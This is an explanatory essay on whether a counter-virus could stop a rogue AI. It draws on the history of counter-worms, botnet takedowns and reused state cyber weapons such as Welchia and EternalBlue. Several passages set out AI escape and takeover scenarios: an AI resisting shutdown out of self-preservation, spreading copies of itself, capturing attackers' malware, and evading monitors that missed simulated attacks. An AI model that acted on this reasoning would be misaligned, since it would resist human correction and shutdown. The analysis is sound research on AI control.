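# Can a software attack stop a more capable AI? The record of counter-malware and cyber-arms races

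## The idea of stopping an AI with a virus

People discussing the risks of artificial intelligence often propose using a computer virus to stop a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. They reason that such an AI is a program on a computer, so another program could attack it. Whether this could work is partly a question about AI and partly one about computer security, where people have been writing code to remove other code since the 1970s.

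*The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay on the website of the security specialist Bruce Schneier, starts from the fact that AI is software running on computers, which is also the basis of the proposal to stop an AI with a virus. However capable the model is, it runs on chips, under an operating system and next to other programs, and that code contains mistakes. In the strongest form of the proposal, an attacker needs to find only one usable mistake and does not have to outthink the AI. The attacker can search in advance on identical machines, with as much help from other AI systems as money will buy, and hold the weapon in reserve. If the AI has made a thousand copies of itself on the same software, one mistake may expose them all. A weapon aimed only at the AI would also spare the hospitals and banks that an internet shutdown would hit. Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, sees this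 advantage in specialised counter-programs but calls them speculative.

People usually raise two objections to the idea of stopping an AI with a virus. The first is that the AI would be more skilled than its attackers, so it would find the flaws in its machines before they did, repair them, and write better weapons than theirs. The second is that the AI would capture the virus, take it apart and use it against its author. The second objection could hold even if the first failed, because a virus that wrecks one copy of the AI may leave another copy with a working weapon to study.

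### Where the proposal and the replies come from

The 1996 film *Independence Day* is the familiar fictional version, although its enemy is an alien fleet, not an AI. A satellite engineer develops a virus with government researchers, flies into the alien mothership aboard a captured fighter and uploads it. The shields fail, a nuclear missile destroys the mothership, and fighter pilots attack the remaining ships. The virus only disables the shields so that other weapons can work, and it has to be carried in on an alien craft that the Americans have held since 1947.

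Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), supplied the general argument behind both replies, though he did not discuss viruses as a weapon against AI. He thinks people underestimate intelligence because they picture a clever professor when they should picture the human species beside other animals. Even guns, which seem more powerful than intelligence, are a product of it. Humans did not need better claws to beat lions, because "we invented the battleground", he writes. Applied to computer security, the argument suggests that an AI might avoid the kind of contest the virus was built for. But Yudkowsky also objects to reasoning that jumps from what an AI could do to what it would do without accounting for its motive. The claim that "the AI would capture the virus" makes that jump unless someone explains why the AI would want to.

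Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists hacking among the "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, gives hacking's uses as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control. The list doesn't include turning an attacker's virus around, so the capture reply extends Bostrom's idea and can't rest on his authority alone. Bostrom also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a condition people tend to drop when they repeat the argument. An AI that codes better than any single human or company falls well short of that, and the outcome of a virus attack on it is uncertain. The same post quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence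 must bring an equally large gain in power and suggests that a supercomputer may be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

People on internet forums then used these arguments to answer the question "why not just unplug it?" *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) adds what the arguments lacked, a motive for the AI to resist. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate none if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. This follows the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues that self-preservation serves almost any goal. The virus in this text is the AI's own. It infects every computer in the world and fills the spare memory with partial copies of the AI, which join over the network into full ones. *Memetic Judo #2* comes closest to arguing that an AI could out-code its human attackers. It argues that an AI with expert programming skill could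 write new viruses much faster than a person, and vary them so much that defences which look for known forms would miss many of them. This argument is about the AI as attacker, and does not show that the AI could keep its own machines free of flaws.

Other forum posts lend the proposal some support. *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat* raises the possibility of a virus that can read the programs on a computer and work out how to exploit them, without being generally intelligent. The post presents this as a danger, but it also helps the proposal. If a program can be skilled at security without general intelligence, the attackers' weapon could be better at security than the AI it attacks. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* concedes that people can still unplug or reboot the machines running today's misbehaving agents, and says the outcome with a stronger agent would depend on what it faces.

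### The security terms, in one example

Suppose a town library lets readers reserve books through a form on its website. The programmer left room for a name of 100 characters but forgot to check the length, so a longer name spills into memory that the program uses for something else. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability, such as a long name written so that the spill gives an attacker control of the computer. *Unwanted privilege escalation*, a University of Oregon course page, separates remote exploits, which anyone on the network can attempt, from local exploits, which require some legitimate access to the system first. The long name is a remote exploit, and a local one might turn a librarian's ordinary login into an administrator's.

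The exploit only gets the attacker in. The payload then does the intended work, such as erasing the list of reservations. A vulnerability is a zero-day if an attacker exploits it before the maker of the form has a fix. The fix is called a patch. Here it is a line of code that rejects long names, and it protects the library only once somebody installs it.

Malicious code that copies itself comes in two main kinds. A virus attaches itself to other programs, so it would reach the library's branch office when a librarian copied the reservation program there. A worm spreads across networks by itself, so it would move from this library's form to every other library that uses the same one. People who talk of stopping an AI "with a virus" seldom have this distinction in mind, and a worm often fits what they describe better. Many such programs also keep a command channel, a link through which their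 operator sends orders and updates. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can send input to the library's system or gain access to it: the form, the staff's e-mail, the passwords, and the supplier that delivers updates.

An AI that captured the program could reuse the exploit on unpatched machines, replace the payload with its own, or seize the command channel and give orders to every other copy. The attackers could prevent the last of these by sending out a program with no command channel, but then they couldn't correct it after release. They could also patch their own machines first, but a patch shared widely enough to protect everyone might also reach the AI and close the hole the attack depends on.

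### What there is to attack

Suppose the library now installs an AI model that answers readers' questions and orders new books by itself. Because it orders books, it is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. An attacker could attack it at any of six layers.

| Layer | In the library's system | What an attack there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The texts from which the model learned | Plant a hidden fault that shows up later |
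| Weights | The file of numbers that training produced, which determines how the model responds | Alter, steal or erase the model itself |
| Software that runs the model | The program that loads the weights and passes text in and out | Stop the model or change its output |
| Host computer and hardware | The operating system, the chips, the power supply | Crash the machine or wipe its disk |
| Credentials | The password to the ordering account | Lock the agent out of what it needs |
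| Inputs | Readers' questions, web pages, e-mails | Make the model fail or obey a stranger |

Attacks through an AI's inputs don't require a flaw in the code around the model. An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a system fail, even though the system performs well on ordinary inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the AI reads, and the AI treats that text as an instruction.

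The other layers explain why a capable model can run on a badly defended machine. When a reader asks a question, software turns the words into numbers, the chips combine those numbers with the weights, and software turns the result back into words. That calculation does not check the reservation form running on the same computer, so the form would still accept a name that is too long even if the library bought a model ten times as capable.

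Intelligence helps the model defend itself only when it has access to the code of the surrounding programs, permission to change it, and authority to restart machines. An agent with these tools might well find the missing check and write the patch, but some flaws would still be beyond its reach. In *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk*, a forum discussion, one contributor points out that if no software update can fix a hardware flaw, somebody has to replace the device, which he expects to be much slower than patching. The discussion also includes an argument in the AI's favour, that a formally verified kernel (an operating-system core mathematically proved to match its specification) might withstand even very capable attackers, apart from hardware flaws that the specification does not capture. Both points are forecasts by forum writers, not measurements.

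Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. So even a developer with highly capable models had vulnerabilities in the software around them. However, the test did not involve a model that was trying to defend itself.

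The lower layers also matter for containing the AI. *Direct help with AI info and computer security* says that safety in practice depends on the AI being unable to find vulnerabilities in its surroundings and on thieves being unable to steal it. A vulnerability that would let a virus in may also let the AI out, so a laboratory that keeps such vulnerabilities open for emergencies weakens its own containment.

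### What would count as stopping it, and where the AI is running

"Stopping" an AI can mean delaying it, disabling one copy, or removing every copy, and an attack that succeeds at one of these may fail at another.

Delaying the AI is the least demanding goal, and it may be enough if people use the time to cut the power. But somebody has to notice the trouble first. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, but this rule doesn't help if there is no alert. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and reliably caught only 8.

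Disabling one copy means ending its work on a particular machine or account. Commercial products are already sold to owners for this purpose. "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce's MuleSoft, halts an agent and then blocks its credentials, without using a virus. Axios notes that this approach is limited because the strongest systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off.

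Removing every copy is far harder. If an attack removes each of $n$ copies with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is $p^n$. With a thousand copies and a success rate of 99 percent, ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is roughly 1 in 23,000. Real copies are not independent. A worm could remove them all by exploiting a flaw they share, but a single patch could also protect them all. *Environments for killing AIs* imagines an attempt that every government supports, with police enforcement, a power blackout and official discs to clean each computer. The author still expects it to fail, because hospitals have their own generators and gamers would restore saved games from infected memory sticks.

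A large AI model cannot spread to household laptops as a small worm can, because its weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes and running them at a useful speed takes specialised chips. If the model were split across computers on the internet, the parts would have to exchange data constantly, and it would probably run very slowly. However, an unused file on a disk is still a copy of the model if someone can start it again.

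Much also depends on who owns the machines the AI runs on. In a well-run data centre, an owner who wants to protect the AI installs patches quickly, watches the network and can give the AI authority to help. An outside attacker has to beat all these defences together, and may be committing a crime or an act of war. An owner who wants the AI gone doesn't need a virus, because they can withdraw its credentials and switch off the servers. A virus is therefore relevant in this setting only when the owner refuses to stop the AI, does not realise what is happening, or has lost control of the machines.

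An AI on stolen machines got in through a vulnerability or a stolen password, and others may be able to get in the same way unless it has closed that route. It cannot easily replace faulty hardware, and the rightful owner can disconnect the machine. But the owner may never notice the AI, and the people attacking it may not know which machines to clean. A captured exploit is also more useful to this AI than to one in a data centre, because it can use the exploit to break into many more computers.

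Past conflicts between programs, and recent ones involving AI, can test the two replies if they answer questions like these:

- When people released a program to remove another program, did it clear every machine, or only some? What did it break on the way?
- How often has somebody caught an attacker's weapon and used it again, and how long did that take? Did it hit the original author, or mostly third parties who had not installed the patch?
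- Does the more capable side win when automated systems attack and defend? If a much weaker attacker can beat a strong AI through its inputs, does the weakness disappear as the AI improves?
- Does extra capability make defence cheaper faster than it makes attack cheaper? There are theoretical limits to consider as well, such as the calculations in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, by which no algorithm can contain a harmful AI, and it is not obvious how far they bind in practice.
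- When real AI agents have got loose, what stopped them: code, or someone with access to the servers?

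## Programs released to remove other programs, 1971–2025

### Creeper, Reaper and Code Red

Ray Tomlinson wrote the first program designed to remove another program. In 1971 his colleague Bob Thomas, at the research company BBN, was building RSEXEC, a system that let a program move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to reach spare capacity or useful data. To demonstrate it, Thomas wrote Creeper, which moved from machine to machine and printed a message daring people to catch it. Tomlinson made a version that also copied itself, and then wrote Reaper, usually dated to 1972, which visited the same machines and ended any copy of Creeper it found.

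Popular histories call Creeper the first virus and Reaper the first antivirus program. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, went back to the few accounts that cite their sources and concluded that Creeper was a worm and was never malicious. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson says that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, and that their operators had given permission. RSEXEC accepted and started both programs, so neither had to break in. The one difficulty he mentions is determining when Reaper had finished, and with 28 machines it could keep a list. When the interviewer asked whether something similar could clear today's viruses off the internet, Tomlinson said that he had thought about it for 45 seconds and didn't think it was practical.

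Later programmers wrote counter-worms to remove another worm or close the flaw it used, but they had neither a list of the machines nor the owners' permission. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. CAIDA, an internet-measurement group in San Diego, counted over 359,000 machines infected in one day. On 1 September a programmer calling himself Herbert HexXer posted the code of a counter-worm, Code Green, to a security mailing list and warned that he took no responsibility for any damage. Another counter-worm, Markus Kern's CRclean, was designed to spread only to machines that had attacked it first. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching* reports that Kern deliberately broke the code before posting it.

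Others released programs to counter worms. *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* (Fisher, 2003) lists two from 2001: Cheese, which tried to repair Linux systems infected by the Li0n worm, and Code Blue, which tried to protect web servers from Code Red.

Ordinary patching measurably slowed Code Red that summer, before Code Green appeared. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a growth model to the worm's traffic. Early in the 19 July outbreak, each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour. A timer in the code then paused the spread, and when it resumed on 1 August the rate was about 0.7. The code was the same, so there must have been fewer machines left to infect. Staniford et al. estimate that slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines had been fixed in the meantime.

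### Welchia against Blaster

Welchia, also called Nachi, is the best-documented counter-worm. Its target, the Blaster worm, began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Blaster infections peaked on 13 August, and Welchia appeared on 18 August.

According to the antivirus company F-Secure, the worm entered Windows XP computers through the flaw that Blaster used, looked for a running process with "msblast" in its name, ended the process and deleted Blaster's file. It then tried to download Microsoft's patch from a list of eight addresses, which covered Windows XP and Windows 2000 in English, Korean and two forms of Chinese. A German or French machine therefore had no matching patch on the list. Patching sometimes failed even when there was a match, and F-Secure advised owners to check it themselves. The worm was set to stop working when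 the computer's clock reached 2004, so an owner could get rid of it early by setting the clock forward. Its code also contained a line of text, never displayed, declaring the author's love for a wife and baby.

Welchia removed Blaster from machines it reached, but its search for more machines caused most of the harm. Before trying to enter a computer, it sent a short message to see whether anything answered, and thousands of infected machines doing this at once flooded their own networks. In *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003), Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec said that some firms could no longer reach critical servers and that the worm was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Welchia could also enter through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software, so patching against Blaster did not keep it out. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove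 Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) also reports Symantec's warnings that Welchia could make Windows 2000 machines unstable and that it left a file-transfer server running on every computer it infected.

Welchia's best-documented damage was to the US Navy. The Navy's new network, the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet, had almost 97,000 users. Blaster had not got in because the Navy's antivirus software already recognised it. The Navy also had Microsoft's patch but was still testing it, after bad experiences with earlier ones. A Navy spokeswoman quoted by IT World Canada said Welchia arrived at 3:05 on the Monday afternoon, and Symantec had no update to detect it until that night. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), the worm nearly stopped web services on 50,000 PCs and clogged e-mail and shared drives. The Navy kept the network running and had contained the worm by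 Wednesday morning. The worm did not affect classified systems or the Marine Corps' computers, most of which had not yet moved to the shared network.

Estimates of the damage differ. Route Fifty's figure of 50,000 PCs would be about half the network. *Navy command engages info warfare campaign* reports that the worm disrupted about two thirds of some 100,000 computers, and *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Weaver, 2003) repeats a news report that three quarters of the network was unusable. The lowest figure is the safest because Route Fifty interviewed one of the network's deputy directors. Even by that figure, Welchia disrupted tens of thousands of computers on a network that had no Blaster outbreak for it to remove.

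A month later Welchia reached the US State Department, which screens visa applicants with a system called CLASS. The system checks them against a database that then held the names of 78,000 suspected terrorists. Naraine (2003), in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, reports that the department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned the network, and that CLASS was down for a few hours. The worm did not damage CLASS, and an Associated Press report described the outage as "not a major problem".

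Analysts disagree about whether Welchia's author meant well. F-Secure calls its effects apparently beneficial. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, point to the backdoor it opened and think the patching served to keep rivals out and to remove a competitor that made the machines unstable. Later versions give mixed evidence. The second, in early 2004, had four ways into a machine instead of two. It also removed files left by another worm, MyDoom, according to DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*. The third overwrote web pages on Japanese-language systems, according to *W32.Welchia.C.Worm*, which is hard to explain as a repair.

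### Rivals and vigilantes, 2004–2017

In 2004 the people removing worms had often written worms themselves. Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old in Germany, released Netsky in February. It spread by e-mail, like its competitors Bagle and MyDoom, and some versions deleted those two from the computers they reached. The worm writers also traded insults in their code. By June there were about 29 versions of Netsky, 28 of Bagle and 10 of MyDoom, so the removals had mainly given each side a reason to release more. Police arrested Jaschan in May, after acquaintances informed on him for a Microsoft reward.

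Jaschan had also written Sasser, a worm that ran a small file server on each infected machine to send out copies of itself. That server had a flaw too, and within weeks another author released Dabber, a worm that used the flaw to enter machines infected with Sasser. Dabber removed Sasser and then opened its own backdoor.

A decade later the contest moved to home routers and cameras, many of which still had their factory passwords. Mirai, a worm that turned such devices into a tool for flooding websites with traffic, held around 600,000 of them at its peak in late 2016. Three other programs went after the same kind of device:

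- Wifatch was already spreading in 2014, before Mirai existed. It closed the remote-login service it had come in through, left a message telling the owner to change the password, and removed other malware. Symantec put it on tens of thousands of devices.
- Hajime appeared in October 2016 and blocked the network ports that Mirai used. Kaspersky, another security company, counted about 300,000 infected devices in April 2017. The protection lasted only until somebody restarted the device, and although the author claimed to be "just a white hat", he could have sent out a harmful payload at any time.
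- BrickerBot, found in 2017, overwrote the device's storage so that neither Mirai nor the owner could use it. Its author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, a number nobody has confirmed.

Mirai outlasted all the programs released to remove it. Its source code had been public since September 2016, so anyone could start a new version, and companies kept selling new devices with default passwords. BrickerBot came closest to removing Mirai permanently, but it did so by destroying the devices. That might be acceptable to someone trying to stop an AI, but the owners of the cameras and routers had not agreed to it.

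### The argument over good worms

Weaver called the Navy outage "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. In a later article, he and Dan Ellis argued that a worm is the wrong tool whether or not the person releasing it has legitimate access to the target machines. Someone with access can install patches through ordinary management software, which reaches exactly the intended machines and can work faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for them. Someone without access commits a crime by releasing the worm, and if it crosses a border, the other country may consider it an act of war.

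They also doubt that anyone could control such a worm. One proposal gave the worm a map of the networks it may enter, but a laptop can carry it to someone else's network that uses the same private addresses. A bad entry in the worm's list also goes out with every copy, whereas one in an ordinary scanning tool affects only the machines on that tool's list. The payload needs long testing, which nobody has time for during an outbreak, and even a correct patch can do harm if installing it restarts a computer that should have stayed on.

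Bruce Schneier raises a more general objection in his 2008 post *Benevolent Worms*. He argues that a good way of distributing software lets people choose what they install, adapts to the machine, keeps a record of what went where, and is easy to stop or undo. Each of these features makes a worm spread less well, because worms spread best when they are small, hard to notice and impossible to halt. Schneier was criticizing Microsoft research, and several readers replied that he had misread it. The research was about efficient ways of passing data between computers and barely mentioned worms. His argument still applies to worms that patch without consent.

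Naraine, who had reported Welchia's damage, made the best-known case for such worms in InternetNews' *It is Time for Some 'Friendly' Worms*, published after the MyDoom outbreak. He argued that people who leave a computer unpatched for months endanger everyone else and might have to accept automatic repair. He wanted antivirus experts, software makers, internet providers, privacy advocates and the US government to agree on laws for testing and releasing "fixer" worms. One of Schneier's readers compared an infected server to a house fire, which people put out without asking for the owner's consent. Another pointed out that a counter-worm uses the same hole as the harmful worm, so it can only reach machines that would have been infected anyway.

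The Navy's experience contradicts that last point, though the argument is a good one. Its antivirus software blocked Blaster but not Welchia, a different program that the software had not yet been updated to recognise.

The fire comparison is harder to dismiss, and a rogue AI would strengthen it. Governments that agreed on the danger could change the law or ignore the owners' objections. They would still face the technical problems of speed and of getting into machines that somebody else already controls.

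### What a head start is worth

Suppose two worms use the same flaw and spread at the same rate, and each closes the flaw behind it so that the other can't follow. The model that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red extends easily to this case. Let $a$ be the share of vulnerable machines that the first worm holds and $b$ the share that the second holds, and let $K$ be the number of machines that one infected computer can find and enter per hour while almost all are still free. Then

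$$\frac{da}{dt} = K\,a\,(1-a-b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = K\,b\,(1-a-b).$$

At every moment both worms grow by the same percentage, so the first worm keeps the proportional lead it had when the second one started.

News reports of a later worm study give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, and the slides of *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* give about 40. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 37 minutes will have infected an average of $2^{60/37} \approx 3.1$ machines after an hour. If the counter-worm then starts on one machine and spreads at the same rate, the worm stays 3.1 times as widespread. The counter-worm ends with $1/(1+3.1)$, or about a quarter, of all the machines, leaving the worm with the rest.

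The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The rates that Staniford and colleagues measured imply a doubling time of 23 minutes in July and 59 minutes in August, when there were fewer machines left to find.

| Worm | Doubling time | First worm's lead after one hour | Final share of a counter-worm released an hour late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | 59 minutes | 2.0 times | 33% |
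| Code Red, the commonly reported rate | 37 minutes | 3.1 times | 25% |
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 23 minutes | 6.0 times | 14% |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | nearly all machines already taken | almost none |

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software and could infect a machine with a single small packet of data. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. To reach a quarter of them before Slammer did, an equally fast counter-worm would have had to start within 14 seconds of Slammer's release. Nobody could write one that quickly, so it would have to be written in advance and released by an automatic alarm.

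Weaver and Ellis simulated nearly this situation with a worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released an equally fast counter-worm once the first worm had infected 0.01 percent of the machines, or 30. In the median run, the counter-worm protected less than 3 percent. The model above gives nearly the same answer, since one copy against thirty should end with one machine in 31. When Weaver and Ellis waited until 0.1 percent were infected, the counter-worm had a negligible effect. Even a counter-worm released at the same moment as the first worm would be expected to protect only half the machines.

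Assuming that an alarm would go off at 30 infections in 300,000 is also optimistic. The best detectors of the time raised just over one false alarm a day, and each false alarm would have released a worm when there was no outbreak to stop.

A counter-worm could try to spread faster than the worm it is meant to remove. Staniford and colleagues describe giving a worm a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets before its release, so that it gets through the slow early phase in seconds. Weaver and Ellis answer that the first attacker can do this too. But a defender with months to prepare might well have a better list than an attacker in a hurry, and I expect the assumption of equal speed to vary more between conflicts than any other part of their case.

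But if the late worm can infect machines that the first one already has, it grows as though the first weren't there, and starting an hour late delays it by only an hour. With Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes, it would infect half of 359,000 machines in about eleven and a half hours, and eventually all of them.

Weaver and Ellis say a counter-worm can displace an earlier worm in three circumstances: the counter-worm's author knows a second flaw that the first author doesn't, the first worm has a flaw of its own, or the first worm's author doesn't care whether it is displaced. Dabber is an example of the second. Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, when Blaster had already peaked, but could still remove it from Windows XP machines because Blaster left open the hole it had used to enter. On Windows 2000, a Blaster infection happened to leave the machine immune to further attack through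 that hole. Many early worms did as little to keep rivals out. Staniford and colleagues found that 20,000 of the machines that attacked one Californian laboratory in 2001 carried two different worms.

By 2006, according to Weaver and Ellis, attackers routinely patched the flaw they had used to break in, and some reportedly fixed unrelated flaws too. An AI that controlled a computer and could patch it would have the same reason to do so. "Digital vermin", the proposed self-spreading programs that would compete with a rogue AI for computers, would therefore need to exploit a flaw that the AI had missed or could not fix.

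### Removal through the malware's own command channel

Another way into infected machines is the command channel, which the malware's operator builds deliberately. Each infected computer regularly contacts a server to get commands. If the police take over that server, or the address that the malware contacts, they can send a command to stop or uninstall the malware. They don't need an exploit or a search for victims, because the infected machines already contact the server. Five operations worked this way.

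| Malware | What the defenders sent | Machines | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, April 2011 | An order to stop running | Over 2 million infected during its lifetime | US civil suit, with a restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut |
| Retadup, July 2019 | A reply that made the malware delete itself | Over 850,000 cleaned | French police operation, approved by a prosecutor |
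| Emotet, January 2021 | An update that cut the malware off and removed it in April | About 1.6 million identified as infected | Criminal investigations in several countries, with German police supplying the update |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | An uninstaller | Over 700,000 identified, some 200,000 of them in the US | US search and seizure warrants |
| PlugX, to January 2025 | The malware's own self-delete command | About 4,258 cleaned in the US | Nine US warrants, alongside a French operation |

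The American authorities were cautious at first. The substitute server told Coreflood to stop running on infected computers in the United States. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to repeat the command. Daily requests to the server from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in about ten days. The FBI uninstalled Coreflood only from the computers whose owners gave written consent, about 19,000 in all. A 2016 change to the federal rules let one judge authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts, and the FBI later removed Qakbot and PlugX without first asking each owner.

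The defenders gained control in different ways. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast found a design flaw in how Retadup communicated with its server, and French police seized the server and replaced it with one that exploited the flaw. Dutch police had access to two of Emotet's main servers. The operators of PlugX, a spying tool that American prosecutors attribute to hackers paid by the Chinese government, had abandoned an address that their malware still contacted. The French security company Sekoia acquired the address in 2023 for seven dollars and found between 90,000 and 100,000 infected machines contacting it every day.

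These operations avoided most of what went wrong with Welchia. They reached only infected computers and produced no flood of traffic, and the FBI tested the PlugX command beforehand to make sure it left the owner's files alone. But they were less complete than the counts suggest. The Emotet and Qakbot removals left any other malware on the machine in place. A removal command can't reach a computer that is switched off, and PlugX could also survive on USB sticks. Emotet's operators were infecting computers again in November 2021, ten months after police took their servers, and Qakbot reappeared within four months of its removal.

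These cases support the reply that an AI would capture the virus and turn it on its author. Five times, people took control of malware they had not written and made it do the opposite of what its operators intended. They did so without being better programmers overall, because one flaw or one lapsed address was enough. An AI couldn't ask a judge for a warrant, but it might break into a server or rent a lapsed address.

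The police, however, used the malware only against itself, and these operations did not damage the malware operators' own computers. An AI that did the same to a virus on its machines would save itself and deprive its attackers of a weapon. It would gain much more from a worm that had spread across the internet in search of it, because the worm's command channel would also reach bystanders' computers.

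Attackers can make such a capture harder by writing worms that accept only orders carrying a cryptographic signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. Staniford and colleagues described such worms in 2002, and Wifatch and Hajime both worked this way. Someone who seizes a server that relays these orders can block them but can't issue new ones, unless the key is also on the server or the program that checks the signature has a flaw.

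## State cyber weapons that others reused, 2010–2026

The police forces that removed Emotet and Qakbot used captured malware only against itself. Other people have obtained state cyber weapons and reused them for attacks in three ways. Some copied the exploit more or less as they found it. Some kept the exploit but replaced the payload, a step that researchers have since automated. Others learned how an attack worked and wrote their own code. Copying takes the least skill but requires the actual code. Learning the method takes much more work, but can start from a recording of the attack or even a published description.

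### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together, though neither government has formally acknowledged this. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm's makers designed it to spread on USB sticks as well. The worm searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Enrichment continued, and the political scientist Rebecca Slayton has argued that the attack probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran.

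The worm also spread beyond Natanz to around 100,000 computers, where it did little because the controllers it targeted were absent. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010. The Chinese company Antiy says that the news became public on 13 July, that it had samples by 15 July, and that it then built a simulated plant to study them. Criminals soon copied one of the worm's exploits, for a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, into ordinary malware. There is no public evidence that anyone reused the part that attacked the centrifuges. Its makers had tailored that part so closely to one plant that anyone who obtained it would have had to redesign it to attack another.

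The evidence that Iran learned from Stuxnet, which was used against it, is weaker than people often suggest. A 2013 NSA briefing note, which The Intercept published in 2015, said Iran had a clear ability to learn from other countries' attacks. The note's example was Shamoon, malware that erased data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012. Four months earlier, someone had erased data in Iran's own oil industry in a similar way. The note supports the idea that Iran copied the method of wiping office computers, which has little in common with Stuxnet's attack on machinery. It is not publicly known whether Iranian engineers took anything technical from Stuxnet.

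### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The best-known reuse of a state weapon began with a leak. Equation Group is security companies' name for a team of hackers they believe to be a unit of the NSA. One of its exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service to take over a computer across a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link, which made it ideal for a worm. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered Equation Group tools for auction, and published more and more of them over the following months. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, gives the dates of the patches and leaks in the table below.

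| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish a list of files, which shows that they hold the "Eternal" exploits |
| 14 February 2017 | Microsoft cancels its monthly patches |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaws behind the main exploits |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish the exploits |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread, 28 days after the leak |
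| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread, 74 days after the leak |

Microsoft released the patch before the leak because the NSA had warned the company once it knew the tool was lost, according to The Washington Post. Users had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry spread, but many did not.

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries, including British hospitals. The American and British governments blame North Korea. The worm checked a web address before it ran and stopped if it got a response, so a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the outbreak on the first day by registering that address. Itkin and Cohen put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Cyence, which models cyber risk for insurers, put it at about four billion. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before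 they leaked* (2019) also puts the cost of each of the two attacks in the billions.

NotPetya did more damage. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired an official estimate of more than ten billion dollars in damage. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identify as Russian military intelligence, first delivered it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a company's network, it spread using two leaked exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from memory. It demanded a ransom, but paying could not recover the files. The worm spread beyond Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft.

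Both groups of attackers copied the exploit and added their own payload. Neither step was hard, because the Shadow Brokers had published working code. Neither worm is known to have harmed the NSA. NotPetya's use of stolen passwords shows that patching one's own machines before releasing a weapon may not protect them all. If one computer on a network was unpatched, the worm could collect an administrator's password there and use it to enter patched computers.

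### Buckeye and the recorded attack

Chinese hackers had some of the same American tools before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) describes an espionage group of that name, also called APT3, which other researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016, more than a year before the leak, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It installed a version of DoublePulsar, the Equation Group's backdoor, using its own tool to exploit two flaws together. One was also used by EternalRomance, another of the leaked exploits. The other was previously unknown, and Microsoft did not patch it until March 2019.

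Buckeye might have found the flaws independently, stolen the tools from an American server or an insider, or captured them when the Americans used them. Independent discovery can't account for the backdoor, most of which was American code. It is also a poor explanation for the exploit. Mark Lechtik of Check Point told Dark Reading that finding exactly the same set of bugs by chance was "very unlikely" (*Chinese Group Built Advanced Trojan by Reverse Engineering NSA Attack Tool*).

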